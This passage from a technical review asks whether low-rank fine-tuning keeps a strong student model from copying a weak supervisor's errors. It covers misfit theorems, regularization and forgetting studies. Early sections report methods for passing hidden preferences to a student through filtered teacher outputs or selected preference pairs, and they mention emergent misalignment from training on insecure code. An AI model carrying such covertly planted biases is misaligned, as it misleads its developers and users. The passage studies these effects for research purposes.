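Feng and colleagues also tested two related settings. In one, phantom transfer, a teacher that favors something such as Catholicism answers ordinary requests, a filter removes answers that refer to the subject, and a student trains on the rest. Students built on Google's Gemma 3 named Catholicism in 54% of answers to relevant questions at rank 8, 26% at rank 256 and 14% after full fine-tuning. An L2 penalty raised the rank-256 figure to 52%. Some of the transfer may come from hints the filter missed, since about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence".

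The other setting, logit-linear selection, uses no text from a biased teacher. The researchers take existing pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better, and keep the pairs where an instruction to love owls would most increase the model's preference for the better answer. They then train a student on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for learning from such comparisons. DPO's β parameter controls a penalty for moving away from the starting model's answers. The penalty uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

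Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 made students write about owls more often. Raising it to 0.64 reversed some or all of the increase. A penalty on a student's answers can therefore strengthen a hidden preference at one setting and weaken it at a higher one.

### A rival finding on rank

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained the same Qwen model on 10,000 sequences per animal. With so little data, full fine-tuning didn't transfer the animal preference, much as in Feng's smaller runs. Among adapters, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. The table shows how often students named the target animal.

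| Student | Cat | Eagle | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.5% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Rank 2 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 0.8% |
| Rank 8 | 39.0% | 22.8% | 10.9% |
| Rank 64 | 10.6% | 35.3% | 21.4% |
| Rank 128 | 1.4% | 71.9% | 13.5% |
| Rank 512 | 1.8% | 6.5% | 0.9% |

The rise and fall in hidden preferences as rank increased depended on the learning rate. Nief and colleagues used a rate of 0.0002 at every rank. Feng and colleagues reproduced the pattern at that rate, but it disappeared when they tuned the rate for each rank. The lowest ranks needed much higher rates. At 0.0002, models trained at those ranks had barely moved from the base model, so their apparent resistance was another case of slow learning. These results therefore don't support choosing a very low or very high rank to avoid hidden preferences.

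Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on the prompt. A short instruction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" and a further sentence, had preceded every training example. The rank-8 student named cat 39.0% of the time with this instruction and only 2.6% of the time without it. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect. This dependence on the prompt offers little protection in weak supervision, because developers will probably use a student with the same kind of prompt it trained on.

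### How far this applies to weak supervisors

Feng and colleagues' experiments differ from weak supervision in four ways that matter.

The teacher was the same model as the student with an added instruction, so it was not weaker, and its preference was a deliberate bias rather than a mistake caused by lack of ability. The student also had no better answer to fall back on, because pretraining doesn't teach a correct way to continue a list of random numbers. A strong student trained on weak labels often does know the right answer, and a restricted update might help it keep to that answer.

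The teacher and student shared a base model, and the transfer depended heavily on this. When a Llama student trained on a million number sequences from the Qwen teacher that preferred cats, it named cat in only a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student trained on the same sequences. In weak-to-strong training, the two models differ in size and often come from different families. But errors in labels for a real task are less hidden than a preference in a list of numbers, so they may transfer between models more easily.

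The effect also doesn't always depend on rank. When the researchers gave the teacher its preference by directly adjusting its internal activity instead of instructing it, the effect was about equally strong at every rank from 1 to 256.

For each rank, the team picked the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so the reported numbers are close to a worst case. When it instead picked the rate that gave the best predictions of held-out number sequences, the preference still weakened as rank increased for cats and dolphins, but it was weak at every rank for owls and dogs. In phantom transfer, changing how the rate was picked made little difference.

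Tuning on held-out weak labels could make matters worse. A student that copies the length supervisor agrees with all of the supervisor's held-out labels, while a student that is always right agrees with only 90%, so a developer who tunes for agreement will choose the student that copies. With the random supervisor, the memorizing student and the correct student both agree with about 90% of the held-out labels, so tuning does no harm.

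There is also evidence that penalties can limit what a model learns. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to Feng and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues kept the bad behavior narrow by penalizing KL divergence from the original model, and Kaczér and colleagues list such penalties among possible defenses.

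These results don't necessarily conflict with Feng's. A penalty that compares answers outside the training task can stop a habit from spreading there. But a supervisor's errors lie inside the task, where the student is supposed to change its answers. A penalty on those inputs would make it harder for the student to learn the supervisor's correct answers as well as its mistakes, unless the base model already gave the right answers.

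In theory, a low rank does little to keep a student from learning systematic errors, and in the closest experiments it made a hidden pattern easier to learn. None of those experiments varied the rank of a student that was learning a real task from a weaker model. A direct test would train students of different ranks on labels from the length and negation supervisors, tune the learning rate for each rank, and count how many new long and negated reviews each student gets wrong.

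## When failing to copy the supervisor makes the student better

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly also copies every mistake, so it can do better than the supervisor only by disagreeing with it. But disagreeing can make the student worse, as in the spam example, where it rejected 1,500 correct labels. Premise 3 of the anchoring argument is that the adapter fails to fit the supervisor's errors rather than the truth. Several theorems give conditions under which something like this holds, and most assume that the student can still represent the truth.

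### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that the misfit can measure how much the student improves. They use average squared error, and their theorem has three conditions:

1. The functions the student can learn form a convex set. If it can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them.
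2. The true function belongs to this set.
3. Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's.

Under these conditions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Suppose there are only two inputs, so we can represent any model as a point whose coordinates are its two answers. For simplicity, we add the squared errors instead of averaging them. The truth is (1, 0) and the supervisor answers (1.3, 0.4). The student can give any first answer, but its second answer is always 0, so it must lie on the horizontal axis. The point on that axis closest to the supervisor is (1.3, 0).

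- The supervisor's error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.
- The misfit is 0.4² = 0.16.
- The student's error is 0.3² = 0.09.

This is Pythagoras' theorem, 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. The restriction removed the supervisor's vertical error and left the horizontal one untouched.

The inequality sign is there because a convex set can have edges. At the student's point, the angle between the line to the supervisor and the line to the truth must be at least 90°. If it were smaller, a small step toward the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor. Convexity guarantees that the student can take this step, so training would not have stopped there. The supervisor is therefore at least as far from the truth as Pythagoras' theorem gives for a right angle. For example, if the student's first answer couldn't exceed 1.2, the student would land at (1.2, 0). Its error of 0.04 and the misfit of 0.17 add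 up to 0.21, less than the supervisor's error of 0.25.

Charikar and colleagues tested this with students that kept their pretrained layers frozen and trained only a linear output layer, so the functions they could learn formed a convex set. On three datasets of molecular properties such as solubility, the gain closely followed the misfit. They also used the theorem to choose among students with different supervisors, picking the one with the lowest supervisor's error minus misfit. On one dataset, this picked the best of eight students. However, the students' true errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24 and exceeded the theorem's upper limit by 0.04 to 0.17. The students probably could not quite represent the true function, and the training data were limited.

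### When the restriction removes truth

Now suppose the truth is (1, 0.5) and the supervisor answers (1.1, 0.5). The student still has to answer 0 to the second input, so it answers (1.1, 0). The supervisor's error is 0.01, and the student's is 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26. The restriction kept the student from copying the supervisor's second answer, which was right. The misfit is 0.25, larger than in the first example, although the student's error is now 26 times its supervisor's.

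When the reachable set is a line or plane like this one, the condition for a gain is simple. Both models have the same horizontal error. If the truth's vertical coordinate is t and the supervisor's is s, the student's vertical error is t² and the supervisor's is (s − t)². The student wins only if

t² < (s − t)²

In other words, the restriction has to remove less truth than error. Li and Cai's formula implies the same condition.

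Charikar and colleagues prove a second theorem for a truth just outside the set. It adds an allowance that grows with √ε, where ε is the smallest error the student could reach with correct labels, and further allowances for limited data. For a truth of (1, 0.1) and a supervisor at (1.3, 0.5), the misfit is 0.25, but the error falls only from 0.25 for the supervisor to 0.10 for the student, a gain of 0.15. The gain is 0.10 less than the misfit, a difference that happens to equal √ε here, since ε = 0.1² = 0.01. Because of the square root, a student that can almost represent the truth may still gain much less than its misfit.

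The team also produced the failure on purpose by swapping the networks in their synthetic experiments, so that the 8-layer network supervised the 2-layer one. The misfit then matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor, instead of how much better. The same thing happened without a swap when they pretrained both networks on much less data, 5 tasks with 250 examples each instead of 10 tasks with 2,000, because the 8-layer network then learned worse features than the 2-layer one. In this theory, a student's strength depends on the quality of its features, which size alone doesn't guarantee.

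A developer with a few correct labels can detect the worst cases. An error can't be negative, so under the theorem's conditions the misfit can't exceed the supervisor's error. In the second example, the misfit is 0.25 and the supervisor's error is 0.01, so at least one condition fails. But a misfit smaller than the supervisor's error doesn't show that the conditions hold.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover LoRA

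Updates of limited rank don't form a convex set. The matrices [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 1]] both have rank one, but their average is half the identity matrix, which has rank two. A rank-1 adapter can make either change but not their average, so it may be unable to take the step toward the truth used in the proof.

Failing to copy the supervisor can also make the student worse, even when the adapter can represent the true update. Suppose a single linear layer has inputs that vary equally in both directions, so the error is the sum of the squared differences between matrix entries. The true task needs the update [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which a rank-1 adapter can make, and the supervisor's labels correspond to [[0.6, 0], [0, 0.7]]. The supervisor's error is 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65. A rank-1 adapter fits these labels best by dropping the 0.6, which leaves a misfit of 0.36, rather than the 0.7, which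 would leave 0.49. Training therefore produces [[0, 0], [0, 0.7]], and the student's error is 1² + 0.7² = 1.49, more than twice its supervisor's. A rank-2 adapter would have copied the supervisor and had an error of 0.65.

The adapter kept the strongest pattern in the labels, which was the error. If the supervisor's entries had been 0.8 and 0.3, the adapter would have kept the 0.8 and dropped the error, and the student would have beaten its supervisor by 0.04 to 0.13. A low rank helps a single linear layer when the truth is the strongest pattern in the labels and the rank is too low to fit the next one as well, but we can't tell from the labels alone whether this is the case.

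Freezing the factor A at its random starting values would make the set convex, because the average of two updates BA with the same A also has that form. But at rank 8 with 4,096 inputs, A covers only 8 random directions. If the needed update is unrelated to A, those directions contain on average 8/4,096, or 0.2%, of its squared norm, so the student would meet the first condition but badly fail the second.

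Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems exclude students whose functions don't form a convex set, though their experiments with such students suggest the relation still roughly holds.

The theorem assumes squared error, but training on yes/no labels usually minimizes cross-entropy. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to cross-entropy, but the student has to minimize a reversed objective. Ordinary training minimizes the KL divergence from the supervisor's probabilities to the student's, and the reversed objective minimizes it from the student's to the supervisor's. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 99% and the student gives it 50%, the ordinary divergence is 0.64 and the reversed one is 1.61. If the student gives 99% and the supervisor 50%, the two values swap. The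 reversed objective therefore penalizes a student more for doubting a confident supervisor and less for being confident where the supervisor is unsure.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju also say that the functions a strong model can learn are often not convex in practice. They address this by averaging the outputs of many classifiers built on the same frozen features. The theorem's extra error term shrinks as the number of classifiers grows, and in their experiments 100 were enough for the student's gain over its supervisor to follow the misfit between them. A LoRA student trained in the usual way does not keep its features frozen or average many classifiers.

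### Which errors average out

The misfit theorem takes the supervisor's errors as given. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, study where those errors come from. In their model, the supervisor trains on n examples whose labels contain random noise of variance σ². Its error is mostly variance, the part that would change if the supervisor trained on a different sample. The student then trains on N of the supervisor's labels.

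The supervisor's features span d_w directions and the student's span d_s. These numbers are the intrinsic dimensions of the two models' features, a relative of the intrinsic dimension of a task. The two sets of directions overlap in d_both dimensions, where partly aligned directions count as fractions. For normally distributed supervisor features,

supervisor's variance = σ² × d_w/n

student's variance = σ²/(n − d_w − 1) × [d_both + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_both)]

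The student inherits the variance in the shared directions however many weak labels it is trained on, but it reduces the variance in the other directions by a factor of d_s/N. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with cars. Suppose the supervisor recognizes a car's brand from the design of the body and the student from the logo. The supervisor's mistakes depend on details of the design that have almost nothing to do with the logo, so for the student they act like random noise and average out.

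In one of the team's synthetic experiments, d_w is 200, d_s is 100 and the overlap is either 10 or 90. With n = 1,000, the formula gives a supervisor variance of 0.200σ².

| Overlap | Weak labels | Inherited | Averaged down | Student's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 0.113 | 0.014 | 0.126 |
| 90 | 10,000 | 0.113 | 0.001 | 0.114 |

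So how random a supervisor's errors look to a student depends on how much the two models' features overlap.

The analysis assumes that both models can represent the truth almost perfectly, so it presupposes much of premise 3. When Dong and colleagues lowered the noise until it was comparable to the error from what the models couldn't represent, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor. With an overlap of 90, the student beat the supervisor but lost to a copy of the strong model trained directly on the n noisy labels. In a test on real data, where the task was to estimate people's ages from photographs, students recovered more of the gap when their features overlapped less with the supervisor's and when the researchers added more noise to the original labels.

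In this formula, a restriction can help by lowering d_s or by removing directions that the student shares with its supervisor. Lowering d_s hardly matters once there are plenty of weak labels, because the part of the error that averages out is already small. Removing shared directions would matter, but LoRA has no way to find them.

### Shrinking the answers and stopping early

Premise 3 is stricter than it needs to be. A student can fail to learn some of what its supervisor gets right and still outperform it, if it avoids copying enough of the supervisor's errors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows this with ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.

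Suppose the supervisor's weights are the true weights plus unrelated noise, and that the squared size is 1 for the true weights and 0.5 for the noise. The supervisor's error is 0.5. A student with plenty of data and a penalty λ learns the supervisor's weights divided by 1 + λ. At λ = 0.5, it keeps two thirds of both the truth and the noise, and its error is

(1/3)² × 1 + (2/3)² × 0.5 ≈ 0.33

This works only because the supervisor had too little regularization. If the supervisor had already shrunk its weights to two thirds, its error would be 0.33, and the same student penalty would give the student an error of 0.41. Moniri and Hassani prove that in this setting a student can never beat a supervisor whose penalty is at or above the best value. If the supervisor's penalty is below that value, a student with more examples than weights can beat it using a small penalty. A student with fewer examples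 than weights needs a penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works.

They describe two other ways a student can outperform its supervisor. A student can beat even a perfectly tuned supervisor if its regularization penalty suits the task better and shrinks the important weights less. It can also learn an easy part of the task from the supervisor and rely on pretraining for a hard part that the supervisor never learned. Weight decay on an adapter can provide the shrinkage needed for the first, but a rank limit alone doesn't.

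Stopping early also shrinks the student's answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object that in results like Charikar's the student can't fit the supervisor's function, so it isn't clear that the student is the stronger model. Their student is a much wider network that could copy its supervisor, and it beats the supervisor only if training stops early enough.

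A two-component example shows why. Let the truth be (1, 0) and the supervisor's answer be (1, 0.3), which has a squared error of 0.09. Suppose the student learns the first component ten times as fast as the second. After time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−t) of the first and 1 − e^(−t/10) of the second.

- At t = 1, the student is at (0.63, 0.03) and its error is 0.136, worse than the supervisor's.
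- At t = 5, it is at (0.99, 0.12) and its error is 0.014.
- At t = 50, it is at (1.00, 0.30) and its error is back to 0.089.

The same mechanism protected slow adapters from random labels, and it depends on the truth lying in the fast components. If the truth were (1, 0.3), stopping early at any point would remove part of it.

Medvedev and colleagues also found that, in their networks, the student's error can't fall below the order of the square of the supervisor's error, no matter when the developer stops training. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's error can be roughly 0.01 at best.

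### What filtering leaves behind

Filtering removes errors caused by noise in the supervisor's training more readily than errors caused by features the supervisor lacks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyze linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. They split the student's error into three parts: the mismatch between the two models' features and the task, the supervisor's noise that reaches the student, and the error from the student's own training. A strong student can reduce the supervisor's noise and recover roughly what the supervisor would have learned with ideal training. But the error from mismatched features remains, because ideal training doesn't add features that the supervisor lacks. For example, a supervisor whose features leave out the word "not" would still miss it after ideal training.

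Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a similar limit without assuming convexity. They show that, once the student is close enough to the truth, the pull toward it is at least μD² − φD, where D is the student's distance from the truth, μ measures the strength of the true signal and φ is a bound on the supervisor's bias. This guarantees progress only while D is larger than φ/μ, which is 0.2 when μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1. The student improves at first, then levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's bias.

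Yao and colleagues' student has no rank limit, but it needs a good starting point, which pretraining provides. In their model, a student with random starting weights does worse than the supervisor even when it trains on correct labels. This supports the part of the anchoring argument that relies on the base model, but it doesn't show that restricting the update helps.

### A student no stronger than its supervisor

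The student may not need any restriction on its capacity. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes a supervisor and a student that are both linear models with p weights each. Both train until they fit their labels exactly, with no penalty and no early stopping. The student can still outperform the supervisor if it trains on fewer weak labels than it has weights.

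A student with p weights that fits m weak labels exactly must copy the supervisor's weights when m ≥ p. When m < p, many settings of the weights fit the labels, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest weights. That setting keeps only the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in the m directions covered by the student's examples. With 1,000 weights and 300 labels, the student keeps 30% of the squared size in each direction on average, and more in directions where the inputs vary a lot. If the truth is concentrated in these high-variance directions and the supervisor's error is more spread out, the student loses a larger share of the error than of the truth. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, truth and error shrink alike and the student gains nothing.

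For some kinds of data, the student outperforms the supervisor with any number of labels below p, as long as that number grows in proportion to p. For others, it needs more than a critical share of p. In a second model, where the student has more features than the supervisor, the filtering can come from the limited number of labels or of features, whichever is scarcer.

These results fit Dong's formula. If the two models share all their features, the averaged part disappears and the student's variance is roughly the supervisor's, so extra labels can't help. These results also fit the experiments in which more number sequences made students more likely to pick up a hidden preference for cats. In large language models, adding more supervisor-labeled examples eventually erases the student's advantage, even when the student is much larger, according to a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues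 that the paper cites.

A set of 20,000 weak labels is far smaller than the number of weights trained by either LoRA (3.4 million in the Llama example) or full fine-tuning (about 8 billion). If fine-tuning behaves roughly like these linear models, the shortage of labels alone keeps both students from copying the supervisor exactly. So if a LoRA student outperforms its supervisor, that isn't evidence that the rank limit helped unless full fine-tuning on the same labels gives a smaller improvement.

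## Whether low-rank training preserves pretrained knowledge

Premise 4 of the anchoring argument is that the base model's pretrained knowledge survives training with an adapter. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on forgetting, in which researchers teach a model a new skill from good data and then test whether it has lost older ones.

### Learning less and forgetting less

In the best-known of these experiments, Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on either Python code or mathematics. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or of web pages about math. Instruction tuning used question-answer pairs, about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for math, for up to 16 passes. They compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all the attention and MLP matrices.

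They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and with the math problems of GSM8K. They measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. In HellaSwag the model chooses how an everyday scene continues, in WinoGrande it chooses what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and in ARC-Challenge it answers grade-school science questions. A higher average means less forgetting.

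The adapters learned less code than full fine-tuning but also forgot less. After 20 billion tokens, full fine-tuning scored 0.263 on HumanEval, rank 256 scored 0.224, and rank 16 scored 0.162. Full fine-tuning had already reached 0.218 after 4 billion tokens. On the forgetting tests at the end of the same runs, rank 256 averaged 0.617 and full fine-tuning averaged 0.545.

In math, the difference in forgetting almost disappeared. Biderman and colleagues compare 0.616 for rank 256 with 0.613 for full fine-tuning, but the second number was measured earlier, at 16 billion tokens. At 20 billion, full fine-tuning scored 0.618. One possible reason for the small difference is that the math web pages contain a lot of ordinary English, which may have helped preserve the model's earlier abilities. Full fine-tuning learned far more math, scoring 0.293 on GSM8K against 0.202 for rank 256.

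### Models that learned equally much

Biderman and colleagues consider it trivial that a model that changes less forgets less, and ask whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning for the same amount of learning. Their published scores allow a rough check, so the table pairs rank-256 adapters with fully fine-tuned models that had learned about as much.

| Training data | Method and length | New skill | Forgetting tests |
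|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | Rank 256, 20 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.617 |
| | Full, 4 billion tokens | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| Math, continued pretraining | Rank 256, 16 billion tokens | 0.203 | 0.620 |
| | Full, 4 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.629 |
| Code, instruction tuning | Rank 256, 4 epochs | 0.498 | 0.631 |
| | Full, 8 epochs | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| Math, instruction tuning | Rank 256, 4 epochs | 0.625 | 0.599 |
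| | Full, 2 epochs | 0.641 | 0.599 |

In continued pretraining on code, matching the models on how much they learned shrinks the gap in forgetting between full fine-tuning and LoRA from 0.072 to 0.018, so about three quarters of the gap came from full fine-tuning's extra learning. In math, full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA on both learning and forgetting. Instruction tuning on code is the strongest case for LoRA. A LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned model with practically the same HumanEval score differ by 0.185 on the forgetting tests, and adding weight decay or dropout to full fine-tuning didn't close that gap. The team found the four datasets too different to conclude that LoRA offers a fundamentally better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

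In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth et al. (2024) trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar accuracy. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, for example, full fine-tuning got 87.5% right and a rank-8 adapter 87.0%. The paper measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on a sample of its pretraining text. Full fine-tuning caused more forgetting than LoRA for all six tasks, so LoRA's advantage wasn't just a result of learning the task less well.

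However, the advantage depended on the training settings. When the team raised the learning rate of a rank-8 adapter, test accuracy stayed about the same but forgetting increased, and at high learning rates the adapter forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model. Holding α at 8 for every rank, instead of setting it to twice the rank, also increased forgetting without changing accuracy much.

### Intruder dimensions

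To find out what in the adapter causes forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues looked at the directions in which each weight matrix acts, ordered by strength. Full fine-tuning mostly keeps the pretrained matrix's strongest directions and adjusts them slightly. LoRA tends to add new ones, which the team calls intruder dimensions. A direction y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

max over i of cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

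where the xᵢ are all the directions of the pretrained matrix, cos is the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) and ε is a threshold the researchers choose.

A direction can be unlike every one of the 4,096 directions that together span the whole space. For example, an equal mixture of all 4,096 has a similarity of only 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of them. If an adapter adds a mixture like this with more strength than any pretrained direction has, it becomes the strongest direction in the layer.

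In Llama-2-7B, adapters with ranks up to 256 had intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions of their matrices. An adapter of rank 2,048 had none there, and fully fine-tuned models almost never did. In the RoBERTa learning-rate experiment, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with how much a model forgot, but it didn't predict the model's accuracy on the new task.

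A correlation doesn't show that the intruder dimensions cause the forgetting, so the team weakened them after training. For the strongest intruder in each matrix, with output direction u, input direction v and strength σ, they set

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Multiplying the intruder direction's strength by λ leaves it unchanged at λ = 1 and removes it at λ = 0. With a rank-8 adapter trained to spot duplicate questions, λ = 0.7 removed 33% of the forgetting without lowering test accuracy. With a rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B trained on math, λ = 0.3 also removed 33% and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening a pretrained direction of similar strength instead increased forgetting.

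This is useful for a developer who wants to protect a model's other abilities, but less encouraging for weak supervision. If the model keeps its new behavior on the training task when the intruder dimension is scaled down, it will probably also keep the errors it copied on that task.

*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses the strengths of a layer's pretrained directions to predict when intruder dimensions will appear. Across 18 adapters on several kinds of model, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the observed one on 82% of layers. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over so many directions that no layer comes close to its threshold. When Xie and Alanwar compared updates of equal norm, forgetting came from the layers that had crossed the threshold, not from the size of the update. Koubbi and colleagues give the norm a larger role, but they used random matrices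 for their equal-norm comparison, and rank did matter for the adapters they trained.

Intruder dimensions can also build up. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning, and fastest at low ranks. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, with average forgetting of 19.9 points under full fine-tuning and 0.6 under LoRA. Yet the fully fine-tuned model finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so it must have learned the tasks much better to begin with. LoRA may have forgotten little because it never learned the tasks well.

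### One curve for learning and forgetting

Most of these comparisons run full fine-tuning at a single learning rate, usually the one that teaches the new task best. But a developer who cares about forgetting could also lower that rate. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained models with both methods at many learning rates, saved checkpoints along the way, and scored each checkpoint separately for learning and forgetting.

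In one study, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. This held for GPT-2 on math, instructions and code, and for Llama-2-7B on math. Higher-rank adapters generally had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. When the researchers kept only the best learning rate for each method, LoRA forgot less, as Biderman and colleagues had found. The two findings are compatible because full fine-tuning can also forget less if it trains more slowly.

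Liu and colleagues did not test the setting where LoRA looked strongest, Llama-2-7B on code instructions. They tested the 7-billion-weight model only on math, where full fine-tuning was already ahead in the table above, and ran their code experiments on GPT-2-small, a far smaller model. Nobody in these studies has checked whether slower full fine-tuning would close the gap of 0.185 on code instructions. Liu and colleagues' result also requires the same kind of optimizer in fine-tuning as in pretraining, since full fine-tuning with a different one forgot more.

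Careful tuning of this sort is rare. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, reviewed 64 papers that compare adapter methods. Only seven clearly documented choosing each method's learning rate from at least three candidates on separate validation data. In their own experiments, Li, Lu and Liu tuned the rate for each of six methods and found that plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. They didn't include full fine-tuning, so the result only ranks the restricted updates against one another.

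Other work suggests that learning and forgetting are closely tied regardless of the method. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, a 2024 study of LoRA, found that a linear function of the loss on the new task strongly predicts how much the model forgets. This would mean that an adapter that fits its training data better also forgets more, and would explain why Sliwa and colleagues needed an extra penalty to improve the trade-off between learning and forgetting.

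Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, looked at the trade-off question by question. They continued the pretraining of six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on educational web pages collected after each model's original training data ended. Then they asked true/false and multiple-choice questions about news from before and after that date. They call the share of questions that a model changed from wrong to right its acquisition, and the share it changed from right to wrong its forgetting. Pooling 191 pairs of these numbers, from different models, learning rates, datasets and LoRA ranks, they fitted one line:

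forgetting = 0.60 × acquisition + 0.025

A run that corrects 20% of the answers should therefore spoil about 14.5%. No run learned a lot while forgetting almost nothing. However, the line's correlation of 0.68 means that it accounts for only a little under half of the variation, so one method could still be somewhat better than another.

In the same study, high-rank LoRA learned nearly as much as full training and preserved no more of what the model already knew. On questions about new events, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.484 before training, 0.540 after full training, 0.525 with a rank-128 adapter and 0.534 with rank 256. On older events, all four versions scored between 0.530 and 0.537. Repeating a run could change a score by 0.015, so even the differences between the trained versions on new events may be noise.

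Biderman and colleagues got a different result from continued pretraining, where even rank 256 stayed well behind full fine-tuning. The type of data probably explains much of the difference. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in Öncel's data were new, and earlier crawls had already visited the rest. Training on those pages partly repeats the original pretraining, which makes the new material easier to learn and protects the old knowledge under either method.

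### Procedures that adapters failed to learn

An adapter can also preserve the base model by failing to learn from the training data. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained models to guide a customer through a branching procedure, such as booking a trip or filing an insurance claim. They drew each procedure as a flowchart and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write conversations that followed paths through it. They trained the models only on the conversations, so the models had to infer the procedure. Claude then played the customer in 200 new conversations per model and graded each one from 1 to 5.

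| Procedure and model | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, 14 steps, 3 billion weights | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support, 14 steps, 8 billion weights | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims, 55 steps, 8 billion weights | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

The scores measure whether the procedure was completed correctly. In travel booking, ranks 16 and 64 did about as badly as rank 32. The adapted models still reached the end of at least 95% of travel conversations, but often by skipping steps or missing information. A second grader, GPT-4.1, also rated full fine-tuning higher in every case, though by smaller margins.

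Dennis and colleagues attribute this to the rank limit. They calculated that the best possible rank-128 matrix could reproduce 43% to 51% of the squared norm of the weight changes made by full fine-tuning, depending on the procedure. They conclude that no learning rate could overcome this limit for a rank-128 adapter.

That conclusion is too strong. The calculation shows only that a rank-128 adapter can't copy the particular change that full fine-tuning made. A different, low-rank change might still teach the procedure. Biderman and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning makes high-rank changes, but warned that this doesn't rule out low-rank solutions.

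The training settings are another possible explanation. The team used one learning rate for all the adapters. Scores for travel booking fell as the rank rose, which a shortage of rank wouldn't explain. Rank-32 adapters reached their lowest loss on held-out conversations after three epochs, but training went on for 20. The paper describes picking the best checkpoint only for full fine-tuning, so the adapters may have trained for too long. In "LoRA Without Regret", high-rank adapters with tuned learning rates matched full fine-tuning on instructions and reasoning problems.

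At its best point, the rank-32 adapter had a lower loss on held-out conversations (0.81) than the fully fine-tuned model (0.89), although it followed the procedure much less well. This is worrying for weak supervision whatever the cause, because a developer who judged the two models by held-out loss would have picked the worse one. Dennis and colleagues didn't measure forgetting, so they can't say whether the adapters kept more of the base model's other abilities.

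### Keeping the right answer to the question in training

The forgetting experiments test whether a model trained on code still understands everyday scenes, but the anchoring argument requires that a model trained on wrong labels for some spam emails still recognizes those emails as spam. A student could copy its supervisor's mistake about every bank notice without its HellaSwag score falling, or lose some commonsense knowledge and still sort bank notices correctly. Adapters can overwrite true beliefs, since Back and colleagues trained some that made models accept that Paris is in Italy.

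Suppose the base model can already sort emails with 80% accuracy, and the weak supervisor has 85%. On 10,000 new emails, their answers might combine like this:

| Base model | Supervisor | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7,000 |
| Right | Wrong | 1,000 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,500 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 500 |

Let k be the share of the 1,000 emails in the second row on which the student keeps the base model's right answer, and l the share of the 1,500 in the third row on which it learns the supervisor's right answer. Suppose also that the student is right whenever both models were right, and wrong whenever both were wrong. Then

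student's accuracy = 0.70 + 0.10k + 0.15l

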